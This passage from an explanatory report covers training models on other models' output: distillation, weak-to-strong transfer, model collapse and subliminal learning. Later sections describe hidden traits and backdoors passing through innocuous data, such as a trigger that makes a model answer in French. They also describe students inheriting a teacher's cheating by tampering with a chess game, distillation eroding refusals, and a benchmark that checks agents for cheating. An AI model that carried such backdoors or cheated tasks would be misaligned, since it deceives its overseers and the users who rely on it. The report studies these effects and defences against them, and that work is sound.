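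Real verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table uses a verifier that accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers.

| Solve rate | At least one success in 16 tries | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 83% |
| 5% | 56% | 51% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% |

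A verifier that works well on moderately hard problems fills the training data with errors on very hard ones, because the teacher produces so many more wrong answers. At a solve rate of 1 per cent, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 500 if the share of accepted answers that are correct is to get back to 83 per cent. Checking also adds little when the teacher is already right 90 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why Guha and colleagues, who used strong teachers, found that verifying answers brought no significant improvement.

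Selection can reinforce only the successes a model already produces, but repeated rounds can enable it to solve harder problems. If a problem has three steps and the model gets each right 20 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem on 0.8 per cent of attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80 per cent, the figure becomes 51 per cent, which provides plenty of correct solutions for the next round of training.

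### Search followed by distillation

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without a stronger player because its own search acted as the teacher. A neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses this output to explore many possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice of move and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero plays both sides, so its opponent improves with it, and the rules of the game determine the winner.

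STaR, in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning, has the same structure, with repeated sampling in place of the search and an answer key in place of the rules. DeepSeek used the same kind of sampling and selection on a large scale to produce the filtered reasoning traces that trained both the final R1 and the smaller students.

These methods depend on an outside judge of success. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to do without one for tasks that nobody can check directly, such as designing a transit system. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

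1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without help.

In one of their test tasks, the model must work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 positions is repeated up to 64 times. A model that can follow one shuffle can follow two by answering twice in a row. Once it has learned to follow two in one step, it can follow four by answering twice, and after six rounds of doubling it can follow all 64. On five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions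 of answers.

However, a hand-written program broke the problems down in these experiments, and it always did so correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide up real problems in this way. Without an outside check, the next model also learns any mistake the person makes in combining the answers.

The developers of the open Cogito models used "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" to train a model to absorb its own reasoning, according to *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived* (2025), a news digest. They borrowed the method's name, but their system works on ordinary reasoning tasks. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 with chains of thought 60 per cent shorter, so the clearest gain is in efficiency. All the models together cost less than $3.5 million to train. But the largest is exactly the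 size of DeepSeek's models, which suggests that its developers started from DeepSeek's published weights. If so, the $3.5 million leaves out the most expensive stage.

### An older model that writes for its successor

OpenAI has confirmed that it used an older model to help train a better one. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3, an earlier reasoning model, to write a synthetic curriculum that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could (transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*). He added that this interaction between generations "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". The newsletter writer thezvi also discusses this remark in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

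GPT-5 did better than o3 on the same tests, including SWE-bench, where it scored 74.9 per cent to o3's 69.1, so the student passed its teacher. But Bubeck did not say how much of the training data came from o3 or what GPT-5 would have scored without it, and OpenAI had also changed other things. Thezvi thinks GPT-5's lower rate of invented facts shows that synthetic data can work, but that its modest gain in general intelligence shows that such data falls short. OpenAI has not released enough information to trace either effect to the curriculum.

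### Several teachers, and one step further

Combining teachers helps when they make different mistakes. If three teachers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all make the same mistakes. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models token by token to supervise a stronger one, and reports significant improvements even on unfamiliar kinds of data.

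When the teachers are specialists in different subjects, the student can easily become a better all-rounder than any of them. Beating each specialist in its own subject is harder, and ordinary on-policy distillation usually stops just short of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, managed it by aiming past the teacher. Their target for the student $\pi$ is

$$\log \pi = \log \pi_T + (\lambda-1)\,(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_0)$$

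up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here $\pi_0$ is the student before training and $\pi_T$ is a specialist made from it by reinforcement learning. With $\lambda = 1$ the student copies the specialist. With a larger $\lambda$ it continues in the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved the specialist. If that training raised a token's probability from 10 to 30 per cent, $\lambda = 1.5$ aims for about 52 per cent before rescaling.

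The method was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with specialists in mathematics and programming. Of the four methods compared, it was the only one to produce a single student that consistently outperformed its specialists. It works only if reinforcement learning stopped too early, so that further change in the same direction would still improve the model.

### What the student already knows

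A student can also learn from a teacher that is worse than itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the people. They first trained it on correct labels, then had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

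$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the large model scores 90 when trained on correct labels, and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

That is about what happened when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much poorer for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, and no single method worked in every setting.

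Burns and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had already learned from pre-training to tell, for instance, a positive review from a negative one, and that the small model's weak labels only indicated which distinction mattered. The small model's errors do not fit that distinction well, so GPT-4 tends not to copy them. Burns and colleagues also point out that pre-training text contains many examples of people doing such tasks well. Skills that no person has demonstrated might be harder to bring out this way.

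### Transferring the change instead of the model

In 2026 researchers applied this idea to reinforcement learning, which gets more expensive as models grow because the model has to write every attempt itself. Training a small model this way and passing the result to a large one would be cheaper, but plain on-policy distillation can make the large model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to match a smaller teacher, JustRL-1.5B. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7 per cent to about 50, below the teacher's 51.3, because the student had copied the teacher's weaknesses along with its skills.

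Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the small model with its own earlier version. The score for token $y_t$ in the student's attempt is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the two models are the small teacher after and before reinforcement learning. Say that training raised the small model's probability of writing "check" at some point from 10 to 30 per cent, and that the large student already writes it 40 per cent of the time. Ordinary distillation gives the token an advantage of ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, and makes the student check less often. Direct-OPD gives it ln(0.30/0.10), or +1.10, and makes the student check more often. A KL penalty keeps the student close to where it started.

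There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. When reinforcement learning maximises a reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible result satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

for a complete answer $y$. Since $Z$ depends only on the question, the two saved models together contain the reward, apart from its scale. The student can therefore train on that reward without a verifier. The equation holds exactly only if training reached the best possible result, which *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, does not assume.

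The table shows how reinforcement learning changed the teacher and how Direct-OPD then changed three students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, the teacher | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1's 7B student | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

Two of the three students already outscored the teacher on both tests, and they still improved. Each transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, while 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion one. Training the small model and transferring the change therefore takes about half as much GPU time as training the large one, and Feng and colleagues found that it also gave better scores for the same number of steps. The saving grows with each additional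 student, which needs only another transfer.

Training on longer attempts did not help. In one comparison, the average AIME score was 48.8 per cent when each training attempt stopped at 2,000 tokens and 45.6 per cent when it stopped at 6,000. This is probably because the scores used in training become less reliable late in a long attempt, as they do in ordinary on-policy distillation.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use a similar difference to construct a teacher that does not exist as a model. At each position they combine three sets of logits:

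$$\pi_{\text{teacher}} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{+} - z_{-})\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{student}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the student, $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$ come from a better and a worse small model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the difference between $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$. The two small models need not come from reinforcement learning. The table shows the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student before and after training with three pairs of small models.

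| Better model / worse model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 4B specialist / same model before reinforcement learning | 17.0 → 51.8 | 57.6 → 60.9 |
| 4B / 0.6B | 17.0 → 23.0 | 57.6 → 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct hint / 4B with a wrong hint | 17.0 → 18.4 | 57.6 → 58.7 |

In the first row, the student passed its mathematics teacher, which scored 48.8, but not its programming teacher, which scored 61.5. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached only 46.5 in mathematics and 58.7 in programming. The teachers were weaker than the student only in size, since the mathematics specialist scored far above the untrained student. The second row is a stricter test because both small models scored below the student. Training on the difference between them still improved the student, but by much less.

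All these transfers are limited because, as *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out, the difference between the two small models contains only what the small model learned. The paper's method trains the student by reinforcement learning with a verifier, and uses the small model's change only to strengthen some of the updates. This takes more compute, but lets the student find solutions that the small model never found.

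### Twenty-five pairs of teachers and students

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements, in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each as both teacher and student, which gives 25 pairs. All the models had the same basic instruction training. The researchers then trained the teachers with reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems, and the students with ordinary on-policy distillation. The scores below are each student's highest on 6,300 other problems.

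Every student that was larger than its teacher finished with a higher score. In some pairs this means little because the student started ahead. The 14-billion-parameter student started at about 73 per cent, while its 0.5-billion teacher scored 39.8, so the more important result is that the student still gained five points. Other pairs are better evidence that a student can pass its teacher. The 7-billion student started at about 61 per cent, slightly below its 1.5-billion teacher's 63.6, and reached 77.5.

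Bao and colleagues fitted the results to a formula for the share of problems that the student still gets wrong at its peak:

$$1 - G = 0.97\; N_S^{-0.30}\; N_T^{\,0.27}\; (1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

$G$ and $G_T$ are the student's and teacher's scores as fractions, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are their sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula instead uses the size and score of a teacher the same size as the student. Halving the teacher's errors almost halves the student's errors, and doubling the student's size removes about a fifth of them. Fitted only to the smaller models, the formula predicted the results for the largest student and the largest teacher to within 0.7 percentage points.

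The exponent on $N_T$ is positive, so the smaller of two teachers with the same score should teach better. The researchers tested this by stopping the 3-billion teacher's reinforcement learning early, when it scored 66.0 per cent. The 7-billion student reached 73.8 per cent with this teacher and 77.5 with the smaller, slightly less accurate one. The formula had predicted 74.1 and 77.1. The smaller teacher probably taught better because more of its score came from reinforcement learning, which the student lacked.

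Making the teacher larger than the student brought little benefit and sometimes lowered the student's score. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger teachers clearly helped up to the student's own size. The 14-billion-parameter student's score rose from 77.7 per cent with the smallest teacher to 87.3 per cent with the largest.

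Early in training, a student's score rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point. Later the gains became irregular, and with the smallest teacher the score often fell again, even as the teacher's ratings of the student's tokens kept improving. The student was learning to raise ratings that were a poor measure of quality, so only a test with known answers could show when to stop training.

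If a small teacher can improve a larger student, that student might teach a still larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues had found that such intermediate steps helped with chess puzzles. Bao and colleagues tried eight chains, each starting from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The table compares them with direct transfer from that teacher. The last two columns give results for a version of Direct-OPD.

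| Student | Start | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, chain | Shift, direct | Shift, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 61% | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | 73% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain did slightly worse than direct transfer, though Bao and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the middle of one chain scored 53.0 per cent, well above the original teacher's 39.8, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned less from it than from the original teacher. Each step seems to pass on a little less of what reinforcement learning had added, and no step adds anything new from outside.

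The objection that a copy cannot exceed its original is strongest when the student trains on text written by a weak teacher. One pass through text from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher lowered every student to roughly the teacher's level. Later on-policy distillation did not reverse the loss, and the 14-billion-parameter student finished 19.4 points lower than it did without that text. Starting with the teacher's text can help a base model learn from a stronger teacher, as Li, Zuo and colleagues found, but it is a poor choice when the student is already better than the teacher.

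Bao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the larger student still beat every transfer from the smallest teacher. Feng and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared the two methods after equal numbers of steps, on harder problems and with much longer answers. Bao and colleagues used one family of models, one subject and answers of at most 2,000 tokens. Their results suggest that the main advantage of a small teacher is that a developer can train it once and use it for a whole family of larger models.

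## What is lost or passed on when models train on model output

In the chains that Bao and colleagues tested, each extra step between teacher and student passed on a little less of what the first teacher had learned. Some of the language itself can also be lost when each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote. Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them, sometimes from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

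### How rare cases disappear

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of model collapse. At first a model loses rare cases. Later its output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample.

Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 per cent, and a model writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is

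$$(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a model writes a particular phrase 1 per cent of the time, and each successor trains on 100 phrases sampled from the model before it, copying their proportions exactly. If the phrase is missing from a sample, the successor never writes it, so no later model can learn it. If it appears twice, the successor writes it 2 per cent of the time, and the next sample may raise or lower that share. The phrase has disappeared by the second generation in 53 per cent of cases and by the third in 62 per cent. The process stops only when a single phrase is left, so in the long run this one has a 99 per cent chance of disappearing and a 1 per cent chance of being the only one left.

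Variety shrinks more slowly. With samples of 100 sentences, the probability that two randomly drawn sentences differ falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation, so it halves in about 69 generations. Larger samples slow this decline and make the 1 per cent phrase less likely to disappear, but rarer phrases can still be lost. A phrase with a probability of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a million sentences.

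Real models also make errors of their own. A network may be too simple to represent its data, and training may not find the best weights. Later models therefore lose rare sentences and produce sentences that the first model never would.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on model output using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, was 34 for the model trained on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model in one chain wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, the damage was minor.

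The method of generating text probably sped up the decline. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over rare ones even when the model has learned them.

### Keeping the original data

That experiment discarded most or all of the original text after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that real training sets instead keep old data as new data is added. The training sets for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three generations.

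They trained a series of small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table shows the fourth-round loss of a 9-million-parameter model whose first-round loss was 1.82. The columns give the temperature at which the models generated their stories.

| Training data in each round | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's stories | 2.39 | 5.82 |
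| Only the latest model's stories, in growing amounts | 2.18 | Not tested |
| The original stories and all models' stories | 1.74 | 1.75 |

The second row shows that a larger training set is not the only reason keeping old data helps. The right-hand column shows how much the generation method matters. A low temperature has much the same effect as beam search, and the loss rose far faster when the new stories replaced the old ones.

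Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round produces $T$ examples with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \qquad\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

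When new data replaces old data, every round adds the same amount to the squared error. When data accumulates instead, the examples from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set at that point, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ as much. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow.

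Keeping the original data when adding model output prevents collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word, meaning error that keeps growing without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) instead compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same total amount of real data, and finds that the mixture generally stays worse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The regression example is consistent with both findings. Ten rounds of accumulated data give 1.55 times the original error, while ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth, so the model's own output does not replace new observations.

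Average loss can also hide the disappearance of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained another type of model on photographs of faces. Even with accumulated data, it gradually stopped generating glasses and accessories, though it had not lost them entirely, because it could still reconstruct photographs that contained them. The TinyStories test was less likely to reveal such losses because OpenAI models had written the original stories in the simple language of a small child.

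### How much real data or checking is enough

No study gives a share of real data that is safe for every model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome qualitatively when the data follows a bell curve, but language has far more rare cases than a bell curve. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved mathematically, and that some models collapse severely even when data accumulates. The best practical evidence is still that, in small language models, keeping all the original data works and keeping 10 per cent helps a great deal.

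The other remedy is to check synthetic data before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on only the verified part of a synthetic dataset did much better than models trained on all of it, and in some cases better than models trained on the full human-written dataset. But a verifier can only choose among the samples it receives. If a model has stopped using a proof technique, checking its proofs will not bring the technique back, so accuracy can rise while variety falls.

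These results make sudden collapse unlikely at companies that keep their older text, select their synthetic data and mix it with web pages. A slow loss of unusual styles, dialects and facts is more plausible and harder to notice. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so the loss would affect those groups more than others.

### A preference hidden in numbers

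In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not see, telling it to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed any answer that contained anything else.
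3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal and compared it with a control student, trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

The first student chose owls more often. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass those on in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

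Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student. The effect varied widely by trait and model. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral showed almost no effect with any trait.

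Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the trait. A simple classifier trained to distinguish ordinary number lists from those of a teacher model with a preference for pandas scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a short argument about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change $\Delta$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change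 and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ at all on these inputs, whatever the inputs are about. The argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because the difference in outputs then mostly reflects other differences between the models.

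*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this covers only the first step from the shared weights, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student, which started with the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

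On 78 per cent of steps, the student's updates pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10 per cent. This is strong evidence that the one-step argument holds for longer training, at least in a small network that copies exact outputs.

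*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the transfer. When adding an animal's direction to the untrained model did not change its preferences, as with frogs and giraffes, the student did not acquire the preference either. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the numbers usually don't pass the preference on to an unrelated student.

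### From preferences to skills and cheating

More complicated traits can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests, leaving out any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved from 27 to 60 per cent at counting letters, while its teacher scored 95 per cent. Adding the best single direction they found to the untrained model gave only 49 per cent, so Blank and colleagues' account does not seem to explain everything that transfers. A student from a different family, NVIDIA's Nemotron, did not improve when trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

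In another test, the teacher had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on numbers it generated answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and never for other prompts. In a third test, Dubiński and colleagues pushed a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model.

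In the chess test and the main backdoor test, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities. When students trained on number lists as plain text instead, passing on the backdoor took 50 times as much data, and the backdoor appeared less often. A company that copies a rival through a text interface therefore gets a weaker signal. It usually also starts from a different model.

The strongest objection is that the effect may depend on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent at rank 32 but only to 10 per cent at rank 512. The transfer disappeared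 when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the test left out the system prompt used in training, with the rank-32 student naming wolves in 13 per cent of its answers.

LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because all the digit network's weights were trained. But nobody has shown that a large language model picks up hidden traits this way in ordinary full-scale training. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA throughout and present their results only as proof that such transfer is possible.

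### Errors, habits and safety training

Most of what a student model inherits from its teacher comes from the visible content of the teacher's answers, not from a hidden signal. The student learns the mistakes in those answers, and more data does not help if the teacher usually makes the same mistake. If a teacher gives the wrong year for a treaty in nine answers out of ten, training on a million answers teaches the student the wrong year more reliably. Unit tests catch this kind of error in code, but most factual prose has no comparable check. The student also learns the teacher's biased judgements, and a judge model can add its own biases when it decides which answers to keep.

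Student models pick up a teacher's style particularly easily. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers took on its authoritative tone without acquiring its knowledge. A single generator can also reduce the variety of a whole dataset, as Qwen 3 did with its repetitive rewrites.

Refusals can weaken without anyone intending it. Before training, the Qwen model used by van der Weijden and colleagues declined 20 to 25 per cent of questions about its favourite politician. A control student fine-tuned on numbers declined at the same rate, but students whose teachers had a favourite politician declined less often. The drop therefore came from the teacher's trait rather than from fine-tuning on numbers.

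Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more directly whether distillation can undo safety training. They made the teachers by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful answers about medicine or sport. The student was the original model, which they trained on harmless prompts, either on varied topics or in mathematics. For the first two methods in the table, another model had filtered out any harmful answers to the varied prompts. The table shows how often the students later gave coherent but harmful or untruthful answers. The original model gave such answers 6.7 per cent of the time, and the teachers 83.3 per cent.

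| Training method | Varied prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The last row matters most for current practice, because the student picked up the harmful tendency even though the teacher wrote none of the text. Removing the student's harmful attempts before each update made no difference. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions still raised the rate to about 22 per cent. A clean dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a well-behaved student when a badly behaved model scores the text.

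Good behaviour transferred even better. When Askin and colleagues used a well-behaved teacher to train students that had already learned to give harmful answers, all three methods brought the students back almost to the original model's level. Distillation therefore does not inherently weaken safety training, and the teacher's behaviour matters more than the method. However, the study's harmful teachers were deliberately made that way, and a commercial teacher with a subtler fault would presumably have a smaller effect.

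### What developers can check

A developer can start by recording which model wrote, selected or graded each part of the training data, and that model's base model. This is easy for text made in-house but may be impossible for web pages. Shumailov and colleagues see no clear way to track model-written text at scale, and suggest that AI companies share information about what their models produce. They also expect text collected before language models were common to become more valuable, which favours the companies that already have it.

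Mixing human text into the training data preserves rare cases. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that using several teachers, or paraphrasing the prompts, reduces the transfer of hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal that carries these traits. But the first paper also cites work in which traits survived both paraphrasing and filtering, so neither method is a reliable defence.

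Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's blocks the transfer in most of the number experiments, but the same paper describes backdoors that crossed between model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model with a hidden instruction selected examples from an existing set of preference comparisons instead of writing new ones. Training on the selected examples made students from other families more sycophantic or more harmful.

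On-policy distillation works best when the teacher is made from the student's own base model, but such a teacher also passes on hidden traits most easily. A developer who wants the efficiency of a closely related teacher therefore has to make sure that the teacher behaves well.

Because the data can look harmless, the student itself needs to be tested. A practical control, used in these experiments, is to train a second student on the same prompts, answered by the unmodified base model, and compare the two. The tests should include the system prompt from training, since without it Nief and colleagues would have missed most of the preference for wolves. Ordinary tests can still miss a backdoor. The students that answered in French behaved normally on every prompt without a woman's name, and a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

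Newer methods look for a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare the weight changes from training on several datasets generated by the same teacher. The tasks differ but the trait stays the same, so the weight change they share indicates the trait. Strengthening that change makes the trait obvious, and removing it suppresses the trait with almost no loss of performance. The method recovered the animal preferences from the original experiments, but these are much simpler than a conditional backdoor or a tendency to cheat.

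## Which jobs in AI development these methods take over

Checking a student model for inherited faults is one of many jobs that remain when a teacher model supplies the data. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists such jobs, following the model of O\*NET, the catalogue economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American occupations. The paper divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The list describes how people do research now, so it would miss progress made in other ways.

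The table places the teacher methods in these phases.

| Phase | Work it covers | What a teacher model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, where to put resources | Nothing directly |
| Design | Research ideas, technical specifications | Nothing directly |
| Build | Code and datasets | Rewritten text, worked solutions, labels, practice tasks |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Rewards, token scores, simulated users and tools |
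| Analyse | Experiments and models | Grades on open-ended tests, reviews of failed attempts |
| Communicate | Findings, status, decisions | Nothing directly |

Teacher models mostly replace labour in building datasets and grading. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, named synthetic data and supervision by models as ways AI contributes directly to AI research. No person wrote the 600,000 reasoning traces used to train R1's students, so the writing would rate close to 5. The dataset as a whole would rate lower, because DeepSeek's staff chose the prompts, the filters and the models to train. Guha and colleagues needed more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for similar data, and they designed those experiments themselves.

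People still build and check many of the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers told Epoch AI that the hard parts of producing more tasks are coordinating a growing number of task builders and keeping quality checks reliable. People's work has shifted from writing examples towards choosing aims, training methods and tests.

### Agents that run the whole pipeline

An agent can take over the recipe as well. It then chooses or writes the training data, trains a model, tests it and decides what to change. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, measured how well agents do this:

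1. The agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and a single H100 chip for ten hours. It gets no training code and no data.
2. It finds data, writes a training program, and trains and tests the model as often as time allows.
3. It submits one trained model, which then answers the benchmark's test questions.
4. A judge model searches the agent's code and data for signs of cheating. A run that cheated gets the untrained model's score.

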